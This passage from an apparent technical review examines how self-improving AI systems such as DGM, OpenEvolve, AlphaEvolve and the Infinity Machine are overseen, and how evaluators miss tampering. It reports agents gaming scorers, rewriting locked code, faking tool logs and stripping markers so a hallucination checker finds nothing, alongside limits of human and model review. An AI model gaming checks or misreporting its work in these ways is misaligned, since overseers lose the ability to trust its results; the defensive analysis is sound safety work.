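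The case also shows why a developer should repeat the isolation tests after changing the foundation model. A fault that weaker models don't exploit can remain in the code for months, then inflate scores when the developer switches to a stronger model. The higher scores would look like the improvement the developer expected from the new model.

DGM's design also gives information about the hidden tests another way to reach the agent. Because o1 sees those tests when it diagnoses a failure, its request for the next modification could describe a test's contents, and the agent could build the answer into its scaffold. The main protection is an instruction to propose general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno's experiments suggest that this instruction has an effect, since DGM did not produce the task-specific tools their attack needed until they changed the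 prompt. The instruction only makes a leak less likely, but withholding the tests from o1 would prevent this one.

### OpenEvolve's unlocked code

OpenEvolve uses the same markers as AlphaEvolve to mark editable code. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvolve 0.5.1 did not enforce them.

They were using OpenEvolve to shrink the KV cache, where a language model stores information about text it has already read. Each evolved program had to choose which parts of the cache to keep, and the evaluator measured how accurately the model could still answer questions about a long text. Without compression, the model scored 95.7 out of 100.

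In an early set of runs, two programs scored 95.6 while keeping every cache entry, although they were supposed to discard most of them. The original code sorted the entries and used `[-k:]` to select the best *k*, but an edit had deleted those five characters. The evaluator checked accuracy but never counted the entries. Once Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. This was scorer gaming, because the model had edited only code that it was allowed to edit.

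Poudel and colleagues then moved the selection step outside the markers and began a longer run. At iteration 1,073 the best program scored 90.70 and appeared to be a real improvement. At iteration 1,264 another program scored 95.61, but the model had rewritten the selection step, which was meant to be locked, and removed the same five characters. They discarded that program, the highest-scoring of the run, and reported the one from iteration 1,073.

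Poudel and colleagues, who call the markers "documentary, not enforced", traced the failure to two omissions. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not tell the model that any code was off limits, and the function that applied the model's edits did not check which code they changed. The model was fairly small and ran without its reasoning mode, so it may simply have made a careless edit that happened to score well. A search that keeps high-scoring programs will preserve such an edit whether it was accidental or deliberate.

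Comparing the code outside the editable block, as Google advises, would have caught the program from iteration 1,264 but not the two earlier ones, whose changes were inside the block. Testing on held-out data would have missed all three, because a program that discards nothing does well on any text. The score of 95.61 came from the evaluator's held-out stage. Counting the retained entries would have caught every case. Poudel and colleagues now do this at each stage and treat a wrong count as an invalid result instead of a low score.

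They also propose making OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers, which they estimate would take about ten lines of code. ShinkaEvolve already has a similar check.

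## Who reviews the changes, and what does the change record show?

An evaluator can miss an edit that a person reading the code would notice, such as the five deleted characters in the OpenEvolve runs. Whether anyone notices depends on what the system saves, how many versions it produces, and who has to approve them.

### What the archive keeps

DGM's archive stores each agent's changes as a diff, a list of the lines added to and removed from its parent's code. Zhang and colleagues also keep the prompts, settings, benchmark results and full agent logs. Anyone who applies the diffs in order, starting from the first agent, can rebuild a later version and find the step that introduced a given line.

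The diff for agent 24 in the SWE-bench run, for example, removes a command that overwrote whole files and adds one that replaces a single piece of text. The new command returns an error if the text is missing or appears more than once. Many of the run's later improvements descend from this agent, and a reader can use the lineage to trace them back to that edit.

*Hyperagents* describes a fuller record, which includes every prompt, tool call, output, diff, failure and evaluation result. Zhang and colleagues have released the logs so that outsiders can audit them.

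In SICA, the best agent so far looks through the archive of stored results, picks something to improve and edits its own code. A false score in the archive can therefore mislead the next version as well as a human reader.

### What the archive leaves out

A diff shows what an agent wrote but not what the code did when it ran. Agent 24's diff doesn't show whether the agent used the new command on any task, or how often the command failed. The task logs may contain that information.

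*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a design framework by two authors at Google, recommends checking that newly added lines run during testing, because otherwise an edit that does nothing can pass by chance. It also recommends keeping logs outside the sandbox in storage that the agent cannot alter, because agents can falsify records they can write to.

The reason for a change is harder to record. DGM saves the issue that o1 wrote, which shows what o1 requested, but the agent may have done other things too. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes a system for evolving agents that train models, in which the editing agent records its changes, the evidence for them and the effects it expects. This changelog is easier to read than a diff, but the agent under review writes it. Sakana AI says DGM's lineage exposed the agents that removed a detector's markers, although a comment in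 one of those diffs presents the edit as a change of log format.

The Infinity Machine is designed to test such explanations. Its meta agent has to predict which tasks an edit will improve, and the kernel compares the prediction with the results. If a meta agent's predictions keep failing, the system uses that agent less often. A correct prediction would show that the agent understood the edit's effect on the score, but the edit could have other effects that the agent left out. Ganesan has not yet been able to try this, because the only change that reached grading came from a separate process that turns past runs into lessons.

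Agents sometimes describe in their working notes how a scorer can be gamed. Ganesan counts four incidents in which agents gamed a scorer. In two, the agents had described the loophole in their reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. One agent wrote that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events" and then submitted 240 of them as possible planets. Reading the notes takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would have missed the other two incidents, and an agent could hide a trick by not mentioning it.

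A lineage can also be incomplete because people change the system. Ganesan replaced the search strategies for mathematics and machine learning by hand, and several of the best results followed. Those edits changed the fixed kernel, so they did not pass through the gate for self-modifications. Someone who read only the agent's changes would not find the cause of the improvement.

### What do the papers mean by human oversight?

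In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues list "human oversight" among their precautions and say they "actively monitor agent performance and code changes". In an appendix on future work, they write that the system evaluates self-modifications "without any human intervention".

Both statements can be true if people watched the run or read the changes afterwards but no change had to wait for their approval, which is probably what happened. A reviewer could have stopped the run or removed an agent, but a bad version could have run its tests and produced children before anyone read its diff.

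The paper's safety section and ethics statement don't report how many diffs people read or how soon they read them, and they don't mention anyone stopping a run. Sakana AI reports that its reviews found changes "focused solely on improving coding capabilities", whereas the paper uses "primarily". The paper's wording leaves room for exceptions, which a safety reviewer would most want to see.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues write that "human oversight is maintained throughout all experiments", but their safety section does not explain what the overseers did. The same section warns that self-modifying systems could "evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". It treats this partly as a question of how much people are willing to trust a system without continually verifying its decisions. It also accepts that sandboxing and controlled evaluation may become strained or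 infeasible as systems grow more capable.

The "oversight mechanisms" that Robeyns and colleagues describe for SICA are software. SICA's overseer, a model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds, reads a record of the agent's calls and messages. The system shortens long entries to save space, so the overseer can miss what was cut.

Ganesan gives the most specific account. In the first fourteen research campaigns, Ganesan chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs, gave feedback on runs, and rechecked every result. In autonomous mode, Ganesan only wrote the goal and started the job. The human work in the earlier campaigns was substantial but mostly concerned the tasks and results. It provides little evidence about how well a person can review an agent's changes to itself, because the system made almost none.

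### How much would a reviewer have to read?

DGM's main run produced 80 versions in about two weeks, or roughly six a day. At 20 minutes per diff, one person could have read them all in about 27 hours. That person could feasibly have read every change before it ran, although the system would have had to wait while the reviewer slept.

Reading the logs is much more work. About half of the 80 children could still edit code and attempted at least 60 tasks each, while the others attempted at most 10. That makes roughly 2,850 attempts, or 200 a day, each with its own log, so a person could realistically read only a sample.

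Repeating each run of an experiment multiplies the review work. One comparison in *Hyperagents* covered five methods, with five runs of each and 100 iterations per run. If each iteration produced one version, the comparison generated 2,500 diffs. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take one person about 21 working weeks.

Program-evolution systems can produce more programs than a reviewer could practically read. An AlphaEvolve customer can request 100,000 programs, which would take almost 1,700 hours to read at one minute each. A reviewer can instead read the winning program and its ancestors. This is a reasonable way to check the result, but it would miss a program that did something harmful while it ran and then scored badly.

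The Infinity Machine instead uses "a handful to about fifteen proposals" per problem. An agent may work for an hour on each one, so there are fewer solutions to read but each has a longer log.

### Can other models do the reading?

SICA has a committee of three language-model judges, each with a different prompt, that reviews every proposed self-modification before the agent implements it. Roesner and Kohno found that the committee approved insecure changes that SICA had learned from tampered benchmarks. The judges could see the changes, so better access to the record would not have helped. Adding more judges of the same kind might not help much either, because models with similar training can overlook the same problem even when their prompts differ.

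*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes a stricter review procedure for an agent that rewrites its own core code while in everyday use. The agent prepares a diff, and the system runs some fixed checks and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the diff changes. A panel of models then reviews the diff and can block it. Before accepting the change, the system computes the fingerprint again and cancels the approval if the diff was edited after the review, so the agent cannot get one version approved and install another.

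The fingerprint guarantees that the panel reviewed the right code, but not that it judged the code well. The review logic is also in the repository that the agent can modify. The owner can choose a mode that protects governance files from ordinary edits, or a more permissive one in which the agent may change them if the panel agrees. In that mode, if the panel wrongly approved a weaker review procedure, later mistakes could become more likely.

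One change in the main deployment affected what a reviewer saw. The agent's in-depth reviews of its own code kept failing because they included more text than the model could read at once. The agent fixed this by ranking files by how many connections they had to the rest of the code and including the most connected ones first. The fix seems sensible, but a dangerous edit in a poorly connected file could now be left out of the review.

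The deployment, which Razzhigaev and colleagues call Hope, had run for 161 days by August 2026 and processed 79.7 billion tokens, or about 495 million a day. People can report faults and suggest changes, but the agent decides which to pursue. An operator has a stop command, which a separate supervisor program handles before it reaches the agent, and a spending limit that the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise. These controls let a person end the run without reading the code, which is useful when the code changes too fast for anyone to follow.

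### Can a score show which changes need a person?

The Infinity Machine reserves human review for suspicious results. If a self-modification raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the kernel holds it for a person to check instead of activating it. A large gain may be a breakthrough, but it may also mean that the agent has found a flaw in the scorer.

The threshold can miss dishonest and unsafe edits. In the one graded session, the existing version already scored so well that no change could have gained more than 0.073, so even a faked perfect score would not have triggered a review. On harder tasks, a series of dishonest edits that each added 0.2 would also stay below the limit. An edit that weakened security without changing the score would not trigger a review either.

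The threshold also applies only to changes in the agent's own scaffold, so it would not have held back the inflated solutions from Ganesan's research campaigns, which were answers to tasks. Using a limit based on the possible remaining gain, and having a person read a random sample of ordinary changes, would cover more cases.

Score-based gates can still catch changes that make an agent worse on new tasks. In an experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, a model rewrote four parts of a coding agent's scaffold, one at a time. One change raised the agent's step limit from 12 to 18. It improved the score on the development tasks but lowered the score on separate validation tasks and exceeded the cost limit. The gate rejected this change and accepted the other three.

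Stricter gates also block improvements. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that keep learned instructions between tasks, found that safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The tests used to select updates agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, so the safeguards worked mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by getting better at telling good ones from bad.

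### Machine checks in place of human approval

In the Infinity Machine's ordinary mode, a scoring program that an agent proposes stays inactive until a person approves it. In autonomous mode, calibration, the adversarial audit and the blind recheck replace that person's approval, and the system logs the approval as automatic, with its grounds. These checks cover only the scoring program and the solution, so they don't replace reading an agent's changes to its own code.

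In the first run, the audit caught the outdated coding-theory record. The first agent had searched research papers, while the auditor also checked a public leaderboard. The kernel rejected the task and sent it back for repair. The first agent corrected the record and extended the scoring range, and the task passed a second audit. The two audits cost $1.90 in total.

Review by a second agent adds less when it depends on the same sources as the first. In the third run, literature databases limited how many requests both the first agent and the auditor could make. The kernel installed the task based on a single table of records, and the final report disclosed this.

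The sorting-network task's score was reversed, but the task still passed every check. The agents' reports contained a clue to the error. The auditor gave the existing record a score of 0.545, while the program gave it 0.455. The auditor's figure would have been right if the range had been entered as intended. The agent that wrote the final report noticed the mismatch but did not work out the cause.

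The mistake could also have hidden a record. The blind recheck examines only the highest-scoring solution, so a record-breaking network with 179 comparisons would have stayed in the archive, unreported. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task, but noticed it and cancelled the job before any agent ran. The proposed fix is to require that better calibration examples score higher than worse ones, which a program can easily check.

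### Why do old versions need new tests?

DGM keeps weak versions because they may help later ones, and the same rule preserves harmful ones. A version that leaks a password or skips a permission check can stay in the archive, and it keeps its score even if someone later finds a fault in the scorer. Of the 104 agent runs in Ganesan's first fourteen campaigns, 39 beat their parent's score. In eight of those, some or all of the gain came from scorer faults that Ganesan later fixed. A search that continued from the recorded scores would treat those gains as real.

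A safe program can also become unsafe when the rules around it change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from DGM's, built a test in which language models repeatedly made programs more efficient. The programs had to check whether each request had permission. One optimisation saved the answer and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. The optimised program passed every test and ran more efficiently.

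The researchers then added a rule that permission could also depend on a grant held elsewhere. Someone could withdraw that grant without changing the token's version number, and an optimised program would go on allowing requests it should have refused. The original program still worked because it checked permission every time.

To test the effect of an archive, the team combined OpenEvolve's controller and database with DGM's original code for choosing parents and updating the archive. They ran 48 histories. When the system chose programs by their old scores, 22 histories still ended with an unsafe program after 100 iterations, although each of their archives contained a correct alternative. The system passed over the alternative because the unsafe program had received a higher score before the rule changed.

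The team also retested the archived programs and updated their scores before continuing the search. With the updated scores and 60 edits per history, all 48 histories ended with a program that passed the original test suite. When the researchers combined events in ways that suite did not cover, three of the 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the search used the old scores. Retesting could find only faults that the tests covered.

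The choice of which programs to retest also matters. In another experiment with 72 histories, the researchers retested only the programs that served as parents for new edits, and 22 unsafe programs remained in use, the same number as with no retesting. Retesting the programs that the system was about to run brought the number to zero on the original suite, even when some of the parents were unsafe.

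Retesting can be expensive. DGM's archive held about 40 agents by the end of its main run, and testing them all on 60 tasks, at $350 per agent, would cost about $14,000, compared with $22,000 for the whole run. A short set of security tests would be much cheaper, and a system can wait to retest an old agent until just before using it. The Infinity Machine similarly rescores a parent whenever it selects one. It saves the scoring program's raw output to avoid repeating slow tests, but recalculates the final score each time, so a corrected scoring range also applies to old solutions.

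### Does rollback restore a safe version?

The DGM researchers write that the lineage of their agents makes it possible to roll back to an earlier version. Choosing the right version takes some care. If an agent acquired a fault at iteration 20, all its descendants may have inherited it, and removing only that agent would leave the fault in them. Another branch may also have developed the same fault independently, which the lineage would not reveal.

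Restoring the latest version that passed its tests may also be unsafe. In the permission experiments, some versions that were the latest to pass the old tests failed the new ones. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* therefore recommends testing an old version under the current rules before restoring it, and pausing the system if no version passes.

A system that rejects bad changes can also go on running a bad program. Suppose it chooses between the current program, $w_{g-1}$, and two proposed replacements, and keeps the current one if all three fail:

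$$w_g=\begin{cases}\text{the best program that passes}, & \text{if any pass}\\ w_{g-1}, & \text{if none pass}\end{cases}$$

The second line leaves a program running after the tests show it is unsafe. The researchers gave two editing models 42 unsafe programs each, and all three options failed in 14 of the 84 cases. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original program made all 14 safe. The original happened to be correct under the rules in that experiment, but a developer would have to confirm that this is true elsewhere.

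Rollback can also affect what agents are allowed to do. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* that several versions of an agent may be running at once. If an agent with a $100 budget produces three successors and each inherits the full amount, the successors can spend $300 in total. If a change needs approval from two agents, two copies of the same agent might provide both approvals. A developer who restores an old version without stopping the newer ones adds another copy with its own budget and vote. The running versions can together exceed the intended limits even if each obeys its own, so the developer has to check their combined permissions.

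## Would tampering with the evaluation be detected?

A developer can roll back a bad version only after noticing that it is bad. In most published cases, people noticed a false score because it was too good to believe or because someone measured the same result another way. Noticing it took anywhere from one round of a search to the entire run. In one case, outsiders found the fault after the developer announced the results.

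### How a DGM agent got past a hidden checker

When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind DGM's SWE-bench agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model reported that six tests of a Django component had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none of them.

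Sakana AI describes such faked logs as DGM hacking its reward function. The logs were unlikely to raise the benchmark score, however, because SWE-bench runs its own hidden tests on the finished code. They harmed the agent's later work because they stayed in the model's context, so the agent carried on as if its changes had passed.

The researchers then tried to evolve agents that faked tool use less often. They replaced the benchmark score with a hallucination score and ran DGM for 150 iterations. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks because the researchers reasoned that an agent that fakes tool use on one task will probably do it on others.

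An agent could earn up to two points on each task. The first was for a log with no faked tool use. The second, available only after the first, was for using tools in every call to Claude. With $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ as the points on the three tasks, the agent's score was

$$H=\frac{h_1+h_2+h_3}{3}$$

Agent 96 scored 1.67, or five points out of six. If each point is all or nothing, its three task scores must have been 2, 2 and 1. In that case, the checker found no faked tool use on any task, and the agent lost a point only because it once called Claude without using a tool.

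Agent 96's ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a faked call from the model's text when no tool had run. Deleting the text lowers the checker's count without stopping the model from inventing calls. But it should also keep the invented result out of the model's context, so the researchers fairly count it as a partial solution.

Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem of invented tool calls. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's code used special markers to label the tool's name, input and result in the log. A model that imitated an earlier tool call would copy the markers too, so the checker searched the model's own text for them. Agent 114's final modification replaced the markers with ordinary labels such as `tool_invocation`. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checker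 would find nothing even if the model kept inventing tool calls.

The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers. They had also hidden the checker's code during self-modification, because they found that hacking was more common when agents could read it. Neither precaution was enough, because the checker's input was a log produced by code that the agent could edit. The checker was intact, but the log no longer contained the necessary evidence.

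Running the same checker on agent 114 again would have produced another 2.0. A separate count of tool calls, kept outside the agent, would have exposed the problem. If that count showed 40 calls and the log contained no markers, the system could reject the log instead of awarding full marks. Ganesan's Infinity Machine already keeps an outside record of commands, which could support such a check.

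Sakana AI says DGM's lineage let the researchers catch the change quickly. Neither the company nor the paper reports how long it took or what first led someone to examine agent 114. Its perfect score after two modifications would have been a good reason. A trick that raised the score only to 1.67 would have attracted less attention, and the diff alone might not have alarmed a reviewer who did not know what the markers were for.

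DGM creates one agent per iteration. If the agents are numbered in that order, agent 114 appeared about three-quarters of the way through the run, and at most 36 more iterations could have followed before someone noticed. Sakana AI writes that DGM removed the markers "in some cases", while the paper documents one case, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

### What exposed the Infinity Machine's agents?

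Ganesan reports that agents disclosed two of the four loopholes themselves. One was the unlimited credit in the planet search, which an agent mentioned in its notebook. The other was the use of uncounted constants in a neural network, which the agents listed in their final message when asked what a reviewer should worry about.

Ganesan found the other two in the scores. One was the failed quantum code that outranked a valid one. The other involved the first version of the planet-search scorer, to which agents submitted impossibly deep dips in starlight, sudden steps in brightness, and about 90 eclipsing binaries (pairs of stars that pass in front of each other). The binaries may have been real, but they were easy to find and were not planets. Ganesan added physical limits and tests for steps and for faults that also affect neighbouring stars.

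The agents usually found a loophole within one iteration of the search. Two of the scorers remained exploitable for a full iteration before Ganesan fixed them. The delay was fairly short, partly because Ganesan checked results between sessions and each problem received few proposals. A system that generates thousands of programs without pausing could build on a false score for much longer.

Even with this attention, faulty scorers inflated the results of eight of the 39 runs that beat their parent's score. Three gamed the scorer outright, two in the neural-network task and one in the quantum-code task. The other five were planet searches scored by scorer versions that Ganesan later found exploitable.

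Agents also reported faults that gave them no advantage. Two agents working on a circuit-routing problem reported that their checking program crashed because someone had left placeholders in it. Another found that one of Ganesan's formulas produced invalid values at a point that mattered for the task. These reports suggest that asking agents about problems with the evaluator is useful, although an agent could still leave out a loophole it was using.

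Some evaluator faults involved no gaming. In a chip-design task, the first simulations produced no output because the simulator mishandled part of the circuit. The evaluator also took its count of layout errors from the first stage of wiring the chip instead of the last. Ganesan writes that these faults would have put wrong numbers in the results if a person had not read the logs.

### Measuring how well a scorer catches false claims

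Ganesan rewrote the planet-search scorer four times, the last time to fix a fault that no agent had exploited. The scorer assumed a single time interval between measurements for each star, so it could accept signals that appeared in only one period of observation. Ganesan found the fault by leaving out one period at a time and checking whether the signal was still detected.

The final scorer accepted 47 of 60 candidates from one list of known planets and planet candidates, 30 of 49 known planets from another, and none of 80 randomly generated false claims. It therefore missed 22% of the first group and 39% of the second. The result for false claims is encouraging but does not prove an error rate of zero. If the scorer accepted a fraction $p$ of such claims, the chance of accepting none in 80 independent tests would be

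$$(1-p)^{80}$$

This is 5% when $p$ is about 3.7%, so the test does not rule out an error rate of up to about that level. Random claims are also easier to reject than claims an agent has designed to fit the rules. Still, the test gives a developer some information about how many real and false results the scorer gets wrong, which is not reported for most of the other systems here.

### AlphaEvolve users had to watch for cheating

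AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function that its user supplies, but its programs can still raise their scores without progress towards the user's goal, which is known as reward hacking. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They describe reward hacking as a frequent failure but do not report how many experiments it affected.

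One program created a new kind of list and changed how its length was calculated. Python allows this because its `len` function gets an object's length from the object's own code. If the evaluator counts points by calling `len` on whatever the program returns, the program can return three points and have them counted as a thousand without changing the evaluator's code.

Running the program again would give the same wrong count. A safer evaluator would have the program write its answer to a file as plain numbers, and would then read the file in a separate process. Code attached to the program's list could not run while the evaluator was counting.

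The AlphaEvolve team tried to catch such problems before a run began. Users could test the initial program and evaluator in a sandbox, and a critique agent checked the set-up for patterns that had caused reward hacks before. Bäuerle and colleagues found this valuable, but hacks still commonly emerged during the search. This is unsurprising, because the critique agent looked for known patterns and examined the set-up before AlphaEvolve had written any of the later programs.

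After that, detection depended largely on the mathematicians. They looked at score charts, the mathematical objects the programs produced, and pictures of those objects. These are much easier to judge than a program of more than a thousand lines. One mathematician recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

Users checked their runs several times on the first day, then usually once a day or after several days. A false score could therefore influence the search for days before anyone saw it. Many users reduced this risk by doing a short exploratory run and correcting the evaluator before starting a long run.

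Google DeepMind's own researchers ran into similar trouble. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also used it to improve a prompt that generates jailbreaks (requests written to get around a model's safeguards) for testing the probes.

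The reported reward hacking happened in the jailbreak search. The scorer counted a missing response as a successful attack, so in some early runs AlphaEvolve favoured extremely long jailbreaks that crashed the servers running the model. Counting a missing response as a failure mitigated the problem. Repeating the original test would not have helped, because a prompt that crashed the server again would still have counted as a success.

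Noisy scores were a different problem in the search for probes. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs, and Kramár and colleagues think much of the early improvement came from lucky training runs. The chosen designs improved less on the test data than their validation scores had suggested. The researchers reduced the noise by training each design several times with different random starting values.

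Luck and tampering can both raise the score that a system optimises while other measures lag. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking some measures that AlphaEvolve does not optimise. They would begin with a small run, find out why those measures lagged, and fix the evaluator before starting a larger run. This works only if the extra measures do not share the evaluator's fault. In the jailbreak search, for example, a second score that also counted missing responses as successes would have risen along with the first.

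### When the best 69 programs use the same trick

A search that keeps high-scoring programs can fill its archive with copies of one exploit. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found an extreme case while checking whether evolutionary search is worth the tokens it uses. They analysed 600 logged runs of 200 iterations each, covering five tasks and three search methods, including OpenEvolve. They compared the best program from evolution with the best of many programs that the same model wrote independently, using the same number of tokens.

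One task was to schedule 300 database transactions efficiently. With the AdaEvolve method, evolution appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06, but the winning program had scheduled only 3 transactions. The scorer measured speed without checking that the schedule was complete, so the program got an excellent score by leaving out the other 297.

In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. Replacing the winner with the runner-up would not have removed the exploit. Someone comparing the ideas in the top ten programs would have read the same exploit in each one, though the repetition might have prompted a closer look.

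Such programs came out on top in only 3 of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs, or 2.5%. But people often repeat a search and keep only the best result. If each run has the same 2.5% chance of ending with the exploit, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs does so is

$$1-(1-0.025)^k$$

The chance that at least one run contains the exploit is 22% for 10 runs and 64% for 40. The exploit scored about 21,000, while the best valid programs scored about 4,400, so a single exploited run was enough to win. A fault that is rare across all runs can therefore be common among published best results.

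Oved and colleagues found the exploit by rerunning logged programs and counting the transactions they placed. They went through each run in order and checked a program only if it scored higher than the best valid program so far, which took about six checks per run instead of 200. After the audit, AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02.

The audit came after the searches had finished. By then, every program in the upper part of the archive used the exploit in three runs, and the researchers dropped those runs from the comparison. Recording how many transactions each program placed would have made the later reruns unnecessary. If the system had also rejected incomplete schedules during the search, the exploit could not have spread.

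### When a rerun repeats the false score

Another task in the study, Cloudcast, shows why running a program again is not always enough to detect tampering. Programs had to plan how to send data across a network cheaply. The scorer calculated the cost from connection details that the program submitted with its plan, rather than from the prices in the original network, so a program could deliver all the data and still understate its cost.

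Rerunning such a program doesn't expose the exploit, because it reproduces both the plan and the false prices. Counting the delivered data doesn't expose it either, because the data does arrive. Oved and colleagues caught the exploit only by comparing the network in the program's answer with the one in the task. As in DGM's hallucination experiment, the scoring code was intact but relied on information that the program controlled.

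An audit found false prices in the winning programs of 2 of the 113 Cloudcast runs that it could rerun. One of these programs was the EvoX method's best result, and correcting it reduced that method's advantage from 1.08 to 1.05. Another seven winning programs would not run again, so the audit could not check them this way.

On a third task, scheduling requests to a language model, the best-scoring program in 22 of 120 runs failed a check on how much work it completed. The scorer could accept a program that served only 2% of requests. The logs for this task recorded the share of requests served, so the researchers could exclude the failing programs without rerunning them.

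The two mathematical tasks had no such winners in 240 runs. Their evaluators checked the submitted objects directly, for example by rejecting an answer if any point lay outside the required triangle. This comparison is good evidence for checking the output itself, although other differences between the tasks may also have affected how easy they were to exploit.

Those results came from GPT-5 mini, and the choice of model mattered. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers found no transaction-scheduling exploits among 118 winning programs, but three Cloudcast winners gave false prices. A scorer that produces no suspicious results with one model may still have a loophole that another model finds.

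### Outsiders found the AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups

Such an error survived until publication in an earlier Sakana AI project. In February 2025, the company announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for Nvidia's GPUs. Sakana claimed that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. The evaluator was supposed to confirm that each program gave the right answer before comparing its speed.

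Within about a day, people outside Sakana AI had examined and run some of the published code. One of them found that a program with a large reported speed-up was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company said it had strengthened the evaluator and would revise its results.

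Publishing the code made the correction possible, because outsiders could measure the programs with tools that did not have the evaluator's flaw. It also helped that speed is easy to test and that the claims were surprising enough to attract experts. An inflated score on an obscure internal task might not have received that attention.

### Can a second agent recognise a false solution?

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tried to catch exploits during the search. Their system, Vesper, resembles AlphaEvolve but assigns a coding agent to work on each new program. After the evaluator scores the program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the second agent flags a program, Vesper does not use it as a parent.

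The test problem was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The best known arrangements score about 2.636. Without the second agent, some runs recorded scores above 10 billion.

Nobody needs an agent to recognise that score as false. The circles' total area cannot exceed the area of the square, so if $r_i$ is the radius of circle $i$,

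$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i\le\sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26}r_i^2}\le\sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}}\approx2.88$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the limit on total area. An evaluator could automatically reject any score above 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues similarly excluded all scores above 3 after the runs without a second agent. A false score of 2.7 would fall below both limits, so the evaluator should also check that every circle fits in the square and that none overlap.

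The second agent flagged 7.8% of the programs GPT-5.2-Codex wrote in one set-up and 16.6% in another, where the coding agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The researchers conclude that more capable models produce more evaluation hacks. The raw scores independently give this some support, since the smaller model never produced an impossible score even without inspection. But the comparison covers two models on one task, with two runs for each set-up.

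Ishibashi and colleagues do not measure the second agent's accuracy. In the set-up with a database, it flagged an average of 92 out of 568 programs per run. Some of those programs may have been legitimate, and some of the other 476 may have contained exploits it missed. Measuring both kinds of error would require testing the agent on programs already known to be legitimate or to contain exploits, as Ganesan did with real planets and false claims.

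The inspections also used part of the token budget, so Vesper tested about a quarter fewer programs when inspection was on. The paper says that inspection improved the results with GPT-5.2-Codex, but the reported best scores do not support this. Without the database, the best valid score was 2.63599 whether inspection was on or off. With the database, it was 2.63110 with inspection on and 2.63599 with it off.

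These results do not settle whether removing exploits helps a search. Vesper keeps five partly separate populations of programs, which may have stopped a false high scorer from taking over. Inspection could matter more in a search with only one population, or on a task where false scores look plausible. It would still make sense to add simple mathematical checks to the evaluator first and use the second agent for what those checks cannot cover.

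Reading code also reveals some faults better than others. An inspector could notice a program that skips transactions or invents its own prices. But it might accept agent 114's change as a new log format, as a hurried person might. If an agent copied a correct solution from a hidden folder, the finished code could look legitimate, and the inspector would need the log of the agent's commands to see where the solution came from.

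### Which safeguard would reveal which fault?

None of these accounts clearly describes an agent editing the grader's files. Such tampering should be relatively easy to detect, because a developer can compare the files with a trusted copy or score the solution again with a clean grader. Developers often protect those files, and agents have found other ways to get false scores.

Scoring a result again helps only if the second evaluation avoids the fault in the first. A clean copy of the grader corrects for altered grading code, but it still gives high scores to results that exploit a loophole in the scoring rule. If the grader's input contains false information, the developer has to get the correct information from a source the agent cannot change.

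| Fault | Example | Result of rerunning the same evaluator | Safeguards that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer gaming | A schedule includes only 3 of 300 transactions | Repeats the false score, even on private data if the rule is the same | Check the output directly; set limits on possible scores; test the scorer on known bad solutions; read the best solutions and the agents' notes |
| Altered grading code | A script reports that every test passed | Repeats the false score if the altered code runs again | Compare the grader's files with a trusted copy; score the solution with a clean grader in a separate container |
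| Altered inputs or logs | DGM's agent removes the markers; a Cloudcast program supplies false prices | Repeats the false score, even with clean grading code | Compare the inputs with the original task data; keep a separate record of the agent's actions; have someone who knows how the grader works review the diffs |
| Answer leak | An agent copies a solution from the task's git history | Passes again, because the copied answer is correct | Search command logs for access to hidden files; try to read the answers from inside the container; test the agent on new tasks whose answers are stored elsewhere |

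## Would an escape from the sandbox be noticed?

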